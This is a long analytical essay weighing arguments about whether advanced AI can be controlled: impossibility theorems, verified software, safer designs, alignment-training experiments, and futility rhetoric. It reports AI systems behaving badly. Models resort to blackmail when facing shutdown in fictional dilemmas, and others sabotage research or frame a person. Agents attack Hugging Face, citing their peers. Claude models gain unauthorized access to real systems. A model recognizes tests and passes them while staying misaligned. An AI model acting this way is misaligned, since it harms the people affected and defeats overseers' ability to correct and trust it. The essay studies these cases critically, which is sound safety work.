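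Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether agents can be controlled or will converge in their behavior, and infer that forcing them to be aligned is impossible. That doesn't follow, because people may still be able to control particular groups of agents, as with single programs. They also say that uncomputability ensures that people or friendly AIs can counteract harmful ones. It doesn't, because a group whose behavior nobody can predict might just as easily unite against people.

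Using different safeguards together can be valuable if their failures are independent. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand cases will both fail once in a million if their failures are unrelated. But models trained on much the same data may share blind spots, in which case a second model adds little protection.

There is also some evidence that agents encourage one another to misbehave. Großmann cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. The incident shows what could go wrong, though it did not test the proposal, because nobody had designed those agents to disagree. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that varied, easily influenced models start with weaker safeguards and need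 more governance.

### Institutions that can absorb failures

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, thinks it is a mistake to look for a property of AI systems that would settle whether they are safe.

*Alignment is not well defined.* People disagree about values and change their minds, and AI may influence what they value. Judging a system by its results does not help. If, in 2000, an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most people would have called that AI aligned. If transformers later do severe harm, the same people might call the AI misaligned, although nothing about it has changed.

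*Alignment is not solvable.* Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Großmann cites the results on verification and filtering, along with evidence that training rewards imperfect substitutes for what people want. Rare failures also add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day.

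*Alignment is not sufficient.* Systems that each behave well can still do harm together. Großmann describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. Organizations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. Harm can also come from volume. Public bodies can cope with objections and applications partly because these take time to write. AI removes that limit, so public bodies could be overwhelmed even if every letter is proper.

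The claim about sufficiency is the most persuasive, because it holds even if alignment research succeeds completely. The claim about solvability is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Großmann accepts that worst-case theorems do not prove that every restricted system is hard to verify, and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. Although people disagree about values, an instruction to shut down is clear enough for most purposes, so the lack of a good definition of alignment does not rule out control.

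Großmann concludes that resources should go at once to reducing harm and making institutions more resilient, because waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people need now. This means monitoring how AI affects society after its release, keeping those who deploy agents accountable, and preparing developers and public bodies to respond together when something goes wrong. If agents flood a public consultation, for example, the agency and the developers should already know whom to call. Großmann still values alignment research as a complement to these measures.

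This is good advice for failures that people can survive, which are the only ones institutions can learn from. Resilience helps much less against the irreversible catastrophe that worries supporters of a ban. Großmann replies that nobody can reliably identify catastrophic risks in advance in a complex society, since small changes may push the society over a threshold. That is a reason to prepare broadly, but it also casts doubt on whether the preparations will be adequate.

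| Proposal | Limit it answers | What it gives up | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that always halt | No algorithm can judge every program | Long-running work, speed and some accuracy | It covers one fixed machine and needs a reliable judge |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Tests cannot cover every situation | Useful actions that nobody can prove safe | The guarantee is only as good as the world model |
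| Five ranked safety values | People cannot specify all their values | Task performance that conflicts with deference | Training may fail to instill the values |
| AI services and Scientist AI | General, self-modifying systems are hard to certify | Generality or autonomy | Users can turn tools into agents |
| Many differing AIs | No algorithm can predict every group of agents | Central control and uniform safeguards | The agents may fail together or join forces |
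| Resilient institutions | No general guarantee of alignment exists | The hope of a permanent solution | They cannot recover from an irreversible failure |

### Whether safer designs can compete

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe systems could plausibly remain competitive with systems that offer no guarantees. The other designs make this look difficult because they often give up what customers pay for. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues acknowledged that penalizing an AI for running too long would reduce what it can do. Developers have been moving in the opposite direction. The later version describes a technique that adds the word "Wait" whenever a model is about to stop reasoning, which makes it reason for longer and improves its answers.

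Safeguarded AI has itself struggled to keep up. General models were improving so quickly that it gave up building specialized ones, and its remaining strategy is to work with the general models. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the program's free tools in training, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. Code can pass every test and still be wrong, whereas a proof has to cover all cases. If this works, verified software could spread because companies find it useful, whatever they think about safety. Their models would get better at writing provably correct code, but the models themselves would not become provably safe.

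Safer designs are most likely to succeed where buyers already insist on guarantees. Airliners and nuclear reactors must meet strict safety standards before anyone can sell them, so they don't have to compete with cheaper, unverified rivals. Most uses of AI have no such requirement. A company that accepts a slower, more limited system bears all the disadvantages itself, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whom a failure would have harmed.

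A safe design also makes only the systems that use it safer. If one laboratory builds a perfectly corrigible agent and another builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, the first laboratory's success may not help anyone. Redirecting research therefore faces the same political problem as a ban, because somebody still has to persuade or compel other laboratories to adopt the safer design. For this reason, ARIA's original plan depended on international agreement about gatekeepers.

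Defensive measures, by contrast, do not need everyone's cooperation. A verified firewall protects a water company even against attacks by AI systems whose makers do not use formal verification. It does not have to compete with a superintelligence in the market, though it would not stop one that found another way in.

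## The case that worst-case theorems should carry little weight

Some people doubt that the theorems require new designs. An undecidability theorem implies that for any checker, someone could write a program that it misjudges. But engineers choose designs they expect to work, test them and abandon the ones that behave strangely, so they may never encounter the kinds of programs used in the proofs. Turing proved his theorem in 1936, and programmers have still built banking systems and aircraft controls that people trust.

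Someone who argues this way can still think AI is dangerous. They argue that how dangerous it is depends on how real systems behave, which a theorem about all possible programs cannot establish.

### Viruses and verified software

Computer security offers a close precedent. In 1984 Fred Cohen defined a computer virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered. He proved that no detector can correctly classify every program as a virus or harmless. As in Turing's proof, an attacker can write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the verdict is "harmless", so either verdict is wrong.

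Cohen also tested a virus on a working Unix system, and in each of five trials it gained full control in under an hour. He concluded that only isolation could guarantee protection, but few computer owners would give up the sharing of programs and data that makes computers useful. Companies instead sold constantly updated scanners that look for known viruses and suspicious behavior. Legislators made it a crime to break into computers or damage them. The United States used its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 to convict Robert Morris, whose worm had spread to roughly 6,000 machines in 1988, and Britain passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990.

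The theorem remained true, but it had little effect on everyday protection. One reason is that a defender can choose which mistakes to risk. A scanner that flags Cohen's self-testing program raises a false alarm, but this is harmless because the program does nothing once flagged. False alarms about useful programs are more harmful. In 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows file for a virus and disabled computers around the world.

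The precedent of computer viruses is less comforting about severe failures. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, and companies recovered because they could rebuild their systems. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence deny that people would get the chance to rebuild after a superintelligence failed. Computer-crime law also works partly because virus writers do not want to go to prison, and nobody knows what would deter an AI.

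Verified software is a better precedent for people who want guarantees. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a machine can run. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that their compiler, CompCert, never changes a program's meaning, even though no algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. They did not need such an algorithm because they could prove, once, that each step of their own compiler preserves the meaning of whatever it translates.

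In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described a tool that generates random programs to expose compiler errors. It found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in widely used compilers, but after six years of processor time it had found no case in which the verified part of the CompCert compiler produced wrong code. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia had by then proved the correctness of the operating-system kernel seL4, and ARIA's program now builds on that kernel's resistance to attackers. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and some 20 person-years.

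Most software has never been proved harmless, and people use it every day. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the paper that proves harm to be undecidable, Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. People still open apps, confident "for all practical purposes" that they are not in one of the troublesome cases. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, because it is harder to make assumptions about programs that learn, but they admit that computability theory cannot answer this question.

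Their doubt exposes a weakness in the argument from engineering. Leroy's team wrote CompCert so that they could reason about it, but nobody writes a language model's weights directly. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training signal, and the training process then produces billions of weights. The precedents therefore apply to AI only if these indirect choices give people enough influence over the result.

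### Whether trained models are easy to shape

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that developers have a great deal of control over AI models. Parents and teachers pass on values even though they cannot see inside a child's brain and control only a small part of what the child experiences, whereas developers choose all of a model's training data, decide which of its actions to reward, and can read or change any of its weights. Pope added that developers can also restore a model to an earlier state and repeat an experiment exactly, which nobody can do with a person. Steven Byrnes, who was much more pessimistic, reported in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, that the two put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

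Belrose and Pope also argued that training should remove hidden plots. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights to improve performance, and weights used for secretly planning a murder could be doing something useful instead. This argument works if plotting doesn't help the model perform well in training. But a model might behave well in training precisely because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Its plotting would then contribute to its good scores, so the pressure to improve performance would not remove it.

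*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* disputes the comparison with children. A child already wants roughly what its parents want, and is unlikely to be clever enough to manipulate them into handing out rewards. A superintelligence would need a goal that stayed safe however hard the system pursued it, and people don't know how to specify such a goal. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them. It grants that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but says the slow pace of interpretability research undermines that hope.

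That objection has held up well. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, but has shifted over the past year towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. What models write is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Belrose and Pope were right that developers can experiment on models in ways that would be impossible with people, but they were too quick to assume that this access would bring control.

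Users regularly find jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its developer's rules, and this is another difficulty for their view. Pope replied that these models are under control, though by different people at different times. But control always belongs to someone in particular, so a developer who wants a model to refuse to help with weapons has lost control of it when a user gets it to help.

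Because Pope thought AI would be easy to control, he saw the main danger as rich companies and governments buying unlimited numbers of perfectly loyal workers and using them to dominate everyone else. He therefore wanted to judge each regulation by whether it concentrates power. He thought that a pause binding all the leading laboratories could spread power by letting others catch up, whereas a pause binding only half of them would help the rest pull ahead. So he could support a pause, though for a very different reason from MIRI's.

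### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similarly calm conclusion without assuming that models are easy to shape. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and organizations learned to use them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a scenario in which even human-level AI has profound effects, but slowly enough for societies to adapt.

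Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect much from alignment alone. They would put much of the defense elsewhere, such as in filters that scan incoming mail, because a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. Other industries already control unreliable parts by giving them as few permissions as possible, monitoring them and installing circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to test AI in minor tasks before using it for major ones, so bad behavior would usually show up while the stakes were low.

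They want governments to make society more resilient and to collect better evidence, for instance through incident reporting and whistleblower protections. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few systems whose failure could affect the whole world.

Someone who agrees with them can accept every undecidability theorem and change no policy, because society would be relying on layers of protection and time to repair them, not on certificates. The disagreement with supporters of a ban is then mostly about pace and whether early failures give fair warning of later ones. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can yet settle the question of pace. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines more chips, better chips and better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. A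 decade of growth at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. This might still produce only slow gains in ability, but a society that needs decades to adapt could not count on having that long.

Early failures give a fair warning only if systems behave the same way in small tasks as they would in large ones. Researchers can test how far good behavior carries over from one situation to another.

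### What experiments on training have found

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why some of Anthropic's models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Across three tests of this kind, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time.

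They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. Newly generated examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These are quite unlike the tests, in which the AI has to act for itself.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
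|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Without this step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

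These results support the optimists on an important point, because a small amount of well-chosen training changed how a model acted in situations unlike its training examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues also found in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that two models can learn different values from identical alignment training if they first read documents describing different values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

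But *Teaching Claude Why* also shows that a good score can mislead. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results without reducing misbehavior in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. They had seen this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on interpretability research, adds that this model could often tell when it was being tested, which makes its perfect score on Anthropic's misalignment tests hard to interpret.

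The experiments also used models that were old by the end of 2026, and Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent AI remains an unsolved problem. By December, Lindsey judged that alignment training in general "often generalizes poorly", and he wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's results can be an exception to this pattern, but the pattern counts against any claim that developers can now reliably make good behavior carry over to new contexts.

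Removing bad training examples is not a reliable remedy either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. It had learned this behavior from the model that wrote its training examples. Deleting certain small sets of examples did not remove the behavior, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. They still do not know which features of the remaining data pass the behavior on.

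Failures have also occurred outside fiction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

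Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC* gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That estimate is a guess, but it is far from both Yampolskiy's certainty and the confidence of Belrose and Pope. Hubinger's judgment and this estimate rest on how models have behaved so far, not on a theorem. Critics of the theorems ask for this kind of evidence, but it does not justify their calm about future AI.

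### When someone looks for the worst case

The main reply to the argument from engineering is that people can learn little from a system's average behavior once someone, or something, is searching for the exceptions. For example, people relied for decades on Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most of the world's servers, while it contained serious flaws that hardly anyone ran into by accident. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found nearly a thousand flaws in it that could let an ordinary user take over the machine. They expect the cost of such runs to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a search that costs a billion dollars in computing today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years.

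Cheap searches help defenders too. The same run drafted patches for the flaws it found, and a developer who searches before release can fix flaws before any attacker sees them. The advantage goes to whoever searches first and can act on the result. Software that nobody maintains stays open to attack. So does a model whose weights are public, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

If the system itself does the searching, no attacker is needed. Suppose an AI agent is choosing a business plan and a checker screens out the harmful ones. One plan in a hundred is harmful, and the checker misses one harmful plan in a thousand. If the agent proposes plans at random, a plan that passes the checker has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful.

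Now suppose that the agent considers a million plans and chooses the most profitable one that passes. About ten of the million are harmful plans that the checker has missed. If fraud pays better than honest business, the agent will almost always choose one of those ten, even though the checker is as accurate as before. With only a hundred plans to choose from, it would choose a harmful one about once in a thousand times. Searching hard for profit is enough to cause this, even if the agent isn't malicious and doesn't know that the checker exists.

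How much the reply matters therefore depends on what the search rewards. If honest plans were the most profitable, searching harder would make the agent safer. It also depends on whether there are any flaws to find. Yang's tool searched for errors in CompCert for years and found none in the verified part, because a proof covers every input, including the worst. Attackers then have to look for a false assumption in the proof. The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, let attackers extract secrets even from programs that contain no mistakes.

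The reply applies to some theorems more than others, because "worst case" can mean the worst input for a given system or the worst system for a given checker. Attackers who try many prompts are looking for a bad input, so the results on testing and filtering matter more, since they concern dangerous inputs that a tester or filter misses. The undecidability theorems concern bad systems, and they matter most when whoever produces the system wants the checker to fail, as a virus writer does. A developer who wants a safe product can instead pick a design that is easy to check.

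Training can put an honest developer in much the same position as someone facing a virus writer. If developers use a checker's verdicts to decide which versions of a model to keep, they favor safe versions, but also unsafe versions that pass the check. Sonnet 4.5 shows how this can happen unintentionally. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training, as Kutasov and colleagues recommend, although a model that recognizes tests may pass those too.

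The theorems would apply most directly to a misaligned AI that writes software for people to approve or designs its own successor. It could study the checker and write a program to defeat it, as Cohen's attacker does. Reviewers can still protect themselves by accepting only programs that come with a proof, since a valid proof holds whoever wrote it, but this works only against harms that someone has described precisely.

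## How impossibility is used to dismiss the problem

People who think the theorems don't matter much usually still want someone to test AI systems, restrict them and fix them when they fail. Others use impossibility as a reason to leave the control problem alone. They say that machines will never be clever enough to need controlling, that machines will take over no matter what people do, that no developer could meet a demand for perfect safety, or that the problem is speculative and distracts people from the harm AI already does.

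The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, found that opponents of political reform since the French Revolution have relied on three kinds of argument. They say that a reform will achieve the opposite of its purpose (perversity), that it will leave the deep structure of society untouched (futility), or that it will endanger some earlier achievement (jeopardy). Applied to AI, the futility argument goes like this:

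1. Some deep fact about machines or the world puts control out of reach.
2. Efforts to control AI therefore change nothing important.
3. So nobody should bother with them.

Efforts that fall short of a goal can still change a great deal. Medicine and sanitation have made nobody immortal, yet people live about twice as long on average as they did in 1900.

Hirschman thought these arguments appealed to people partly because they are so blunt. Someone who says that a reform's drawbacks outweigh its benefits has to compare the two, which is difficult and convinces fewer people, while someone who calls the reform futile can skip the comparison. He added that reactionaries are not the only people who use such arguments, since any group out of power tends to use them against whatever the government is doing. Some efforts really are futile, such as research on perpetual motion machines, and nobody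 should fund them.

### Whether there will be anything to control

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe put human-level AI in the same category as perpetual motion. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022) reports their view that AI will never become uncontrollable, and that engineers cannot even build a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument:

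1. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a person living in a changing environment.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore, no computer will ever have general intelligence like a person's.

They support the third step by arguing that complex systems are non-ergodic. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process, borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9. After 100 rounds, a typical player who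 started with $100 has about 52 cents, while a few very lucky players pull the average up to about $13,000.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has the same problem. A system learns from past data, and if the world keeps changing, a low error rate on that data does not guarantee a low error rate in the future.

This is a good reason to distrust test scores, but a system with no guarantee of success may still succeed. The gamble is also easy to model, as the figures above show, so a non-ergodic process can be described mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are not so simple, but then non-ergodicity alone does not establish their conclusion.

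They also point out that simulating a brain would require knowing the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. But AI developers are not trying to simulate brains. They use training to search for a program that works, which doesn't require anyone to write down the equations of human thought first. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare what machines can do to a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only in part. A partial forecast is still good enough to help people evacuate before a hurricane.

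The 2026 essay predicts that machines will not cope with word sequences absent from their training data. A month later, in November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic completed the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Romero describes, which cannot have been in any training data. Smith had already allowed that machine learning can beat people in confined settings governed entirely by rules, and he might count mathematics among these. The long software jobs that AI agents now finish are harder to classify this way.

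Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the evidence about software. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some official solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23% on a newer test that included private code, compared with over 70% on the old one, though the new tasks were also longer and harder.

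Memorized answers inflate benchmark scores, but correct solutions to some of the flawed problems were marked wrong, which makes models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis, because such benchmarks do not show that models lack the ability.

Even if they were right about human-level intelligence, the control problem would remain. Smith told Dormehl (2022), in *Why AI will never rule the world*, that a machine without a will cannot have an evil will, and "Without an evil will, there's nothing to be afraid of." He then admitted that people can fear machines as they fear guns, because of who is using them. His argument assumes that only a machine with a will can escape its owner's control, but Norbert Wiener's bottle factory has no will and still bankrupts its owner. Similarly, something had gone wrong with OpenAI's control over its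 agents when they attacked Hugging Face, whether or not the agents had a will.

An article in Neuroscience News similarly argues that AI cannot maintain itself without people. It concludes that each industry's own rules, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medicine, are enough and that AI needs no "universal law". It adds that people can simply reprogram a machine that finds a harmful way to follow its instructions, but this assumes that people can control the machine, which is the point in dispute.

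### A theorem about learning to imitate people

A second argument that human-level AI is out of reach comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and may use any method of machine learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs a program A that fits in her computer's memory and, for a random situation s, satisfies

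Pr[A's response is human-like] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here |B| is the number of possible responses, |B_s| is the number a person might give in situation s, and n is the length of the description of s. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 out of 1,000 responses are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

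The theorem says that no method can do this in a feasible amount of time. The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is already known to be intractable. It supplies a source of examples, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true: either some small, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve it as follows:

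1. Run the method on the examples several times.
2. Test the resulting programs on new examples.
3. If the best one beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Since nobody can solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia has no such method. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations.

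Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on data about human behavior, but the proof runs it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern. A method could work well on the first and fail on the second because human behavior is highly structured. For instance, people playing chess almost always make legal moves.

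The same proof would show that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, though computers can learn this easily. The proof never uses any fact about people, so one can replace "human behavior" with "pictures labeled by brightness" and reach the same conclusion. It does establish that no method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. But like the halting problem result, this applies to all cases taken together and does not settle whether a method can learn a particular pattern, such as human behavior.

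Guerzhoy considers repairing the argument by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including cryptographic ones designed to be impossible to reverse, so some human behavior might be unlearnable. But if the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier, and if they omit those steps, the task is no longer natural. He claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human behavior, not that he has proved they can.

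Van Rooij and colleagues mainly argued against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and defended cognitive science against people who treat AI systems as models of the mind. Anyone who uses their theorem to dismiss the control problem must also assume that an AI has to resemble people to be dangerous. But an AI can find flaws in other people's software without thinking or behaving like a person.

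### Succession as inevitable

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that machines will become far more intelligent than people and that people should welcome this. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect AI to succeed humanity:

1. No government or organization runs the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
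2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton says the successors could be digital minds or AI-enhanced people. These are very different outcomes, since people who chose to enhance themselves would not have lost control to anyone. The fourth reason also has exceptions, such as elected politicians who give orders to cleverer generals and scientists.

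Even if Sutton is right about succession, people have a reason to try to influence how it happens, because, as he told Patel, it could still turn out well or badly. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's reasons and still wanted to influence it. He said a Russian who was tired of the tsar should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. He also compared AI to children, whose parents can't plan their careers but can teach them to be honest.

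Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, and thought that people who try to settle the whole future end up fighting over it. He preferred that they work on local goals. But he also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. Change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and to refuse it they need at least a modest kind of control, the ability to stop a machine.

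In the abstract of his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton goes further, saying that if AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Inevitability is a poor reason to embrace anything. Death is inevitable, but people still go to the doctor. Sutton would have to show that AI successors will be better than us, or that nothing people do can affect when they arrive and what they are like. He did tell Patel that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", but it could still get worse.

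Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, appeal to physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement of their views, traces life to matter's tendency to rearrange itself in ways that extract energy from its surroundings. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* approvingly quotes a passage saying that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations. Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising* that, according to the movement's manifesto, the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

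If nothing could stop AI development, accelerationists would not need to campaign for it. They presumably do so because they fear that laws and public opinion could slow it down, and if that is true, efforts to control AI are not futile. Physics also has no bearing on what people should want. Iron tends to rust, for example, but people paint bridges to prevent it.

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people believe humanity should make way for AI, but that some of them are very influential. Their view could therefore affect what companies build even if most voters would reject it.

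### Rules that demand perfect safety

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known version of another futility argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that societies become safer by trial and error. If people need a guarantee that something will do no harm before they try it, they can try nothing, including the things that would have made them safer. Early surgery killed many patients, for example, but surgeons could not have improved it without operating.

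The theorems seem to strengthen this argument. No procedure can certify every program, and no finite set of tests can rule out every rare failure. Most developers therefore could not comply with a law that required a guarantee of safety for any AI system. They could call such a law pointless for that reason, or dishonest because it is really a ban.

But this objection applies only to laws that demand perfection, and few safety laws do. Aviation regulators accept a small risk of crashes, and even Dalrymple and colleagues, who want AI systems to come with guarantees, would settle for an upper limit on the probability of harm. A law can also be legitimate even if nobody can meet its conditions. Many countries prohibit cloning human beings. If one of them instead allowed cloning only with proof that it was safe, the effect would be the same for now. Legislators who want a ban should draft the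 law to say so openly rather than drop it.

Wildavsky's argument also assumes that people survive their errors and learn from them, which supporters of a ban on superintelligence deny.

Sutton objects to safety rules for a different reason: he worries about who holds power. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* covers a talk in which he made this case, and in the abstract of his 2026 talk he calls for decentralized cooperation instead. His worry may be a good one, but it would apply just as much if perfect safety were possible, so the theorems don't support it.

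In his later book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, Hirschman advised people to assess the risks of both action and inaction and to guard against both as far as possible. A critic who counts only the downsides of a rule has considered only the risks of action. Hirschman also reminded those who predict disasters that the worst does not always happen, which is fair advice to supporters of a ban.

### Extinction as a distraction

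In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public debate handles risk, discusses their editorial at length. A House of Lords committee likewise said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that catastrophic risks cannot be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, also argues that it is unfair for rich countries to concentrate on existential risk, because in doing so they draw more investment into AI while ignoring people elsewhere who are suffering now.

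The argument that worrying about extinction distracts from present harms is closer to Hirschman's jeopardy argument than to his futility argument, because the critics fear for work already under way. The claim that advanced AI can't be controlled can make the argument seem stronger, since time spent on a problem nobody can solve looks wasted. The argument assumes that people who worry more about extinction will worry less about present harms.

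*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this assumption with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

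Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realized that the answers might mix how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be, so they added separate questions about each. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

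| Rating of present harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

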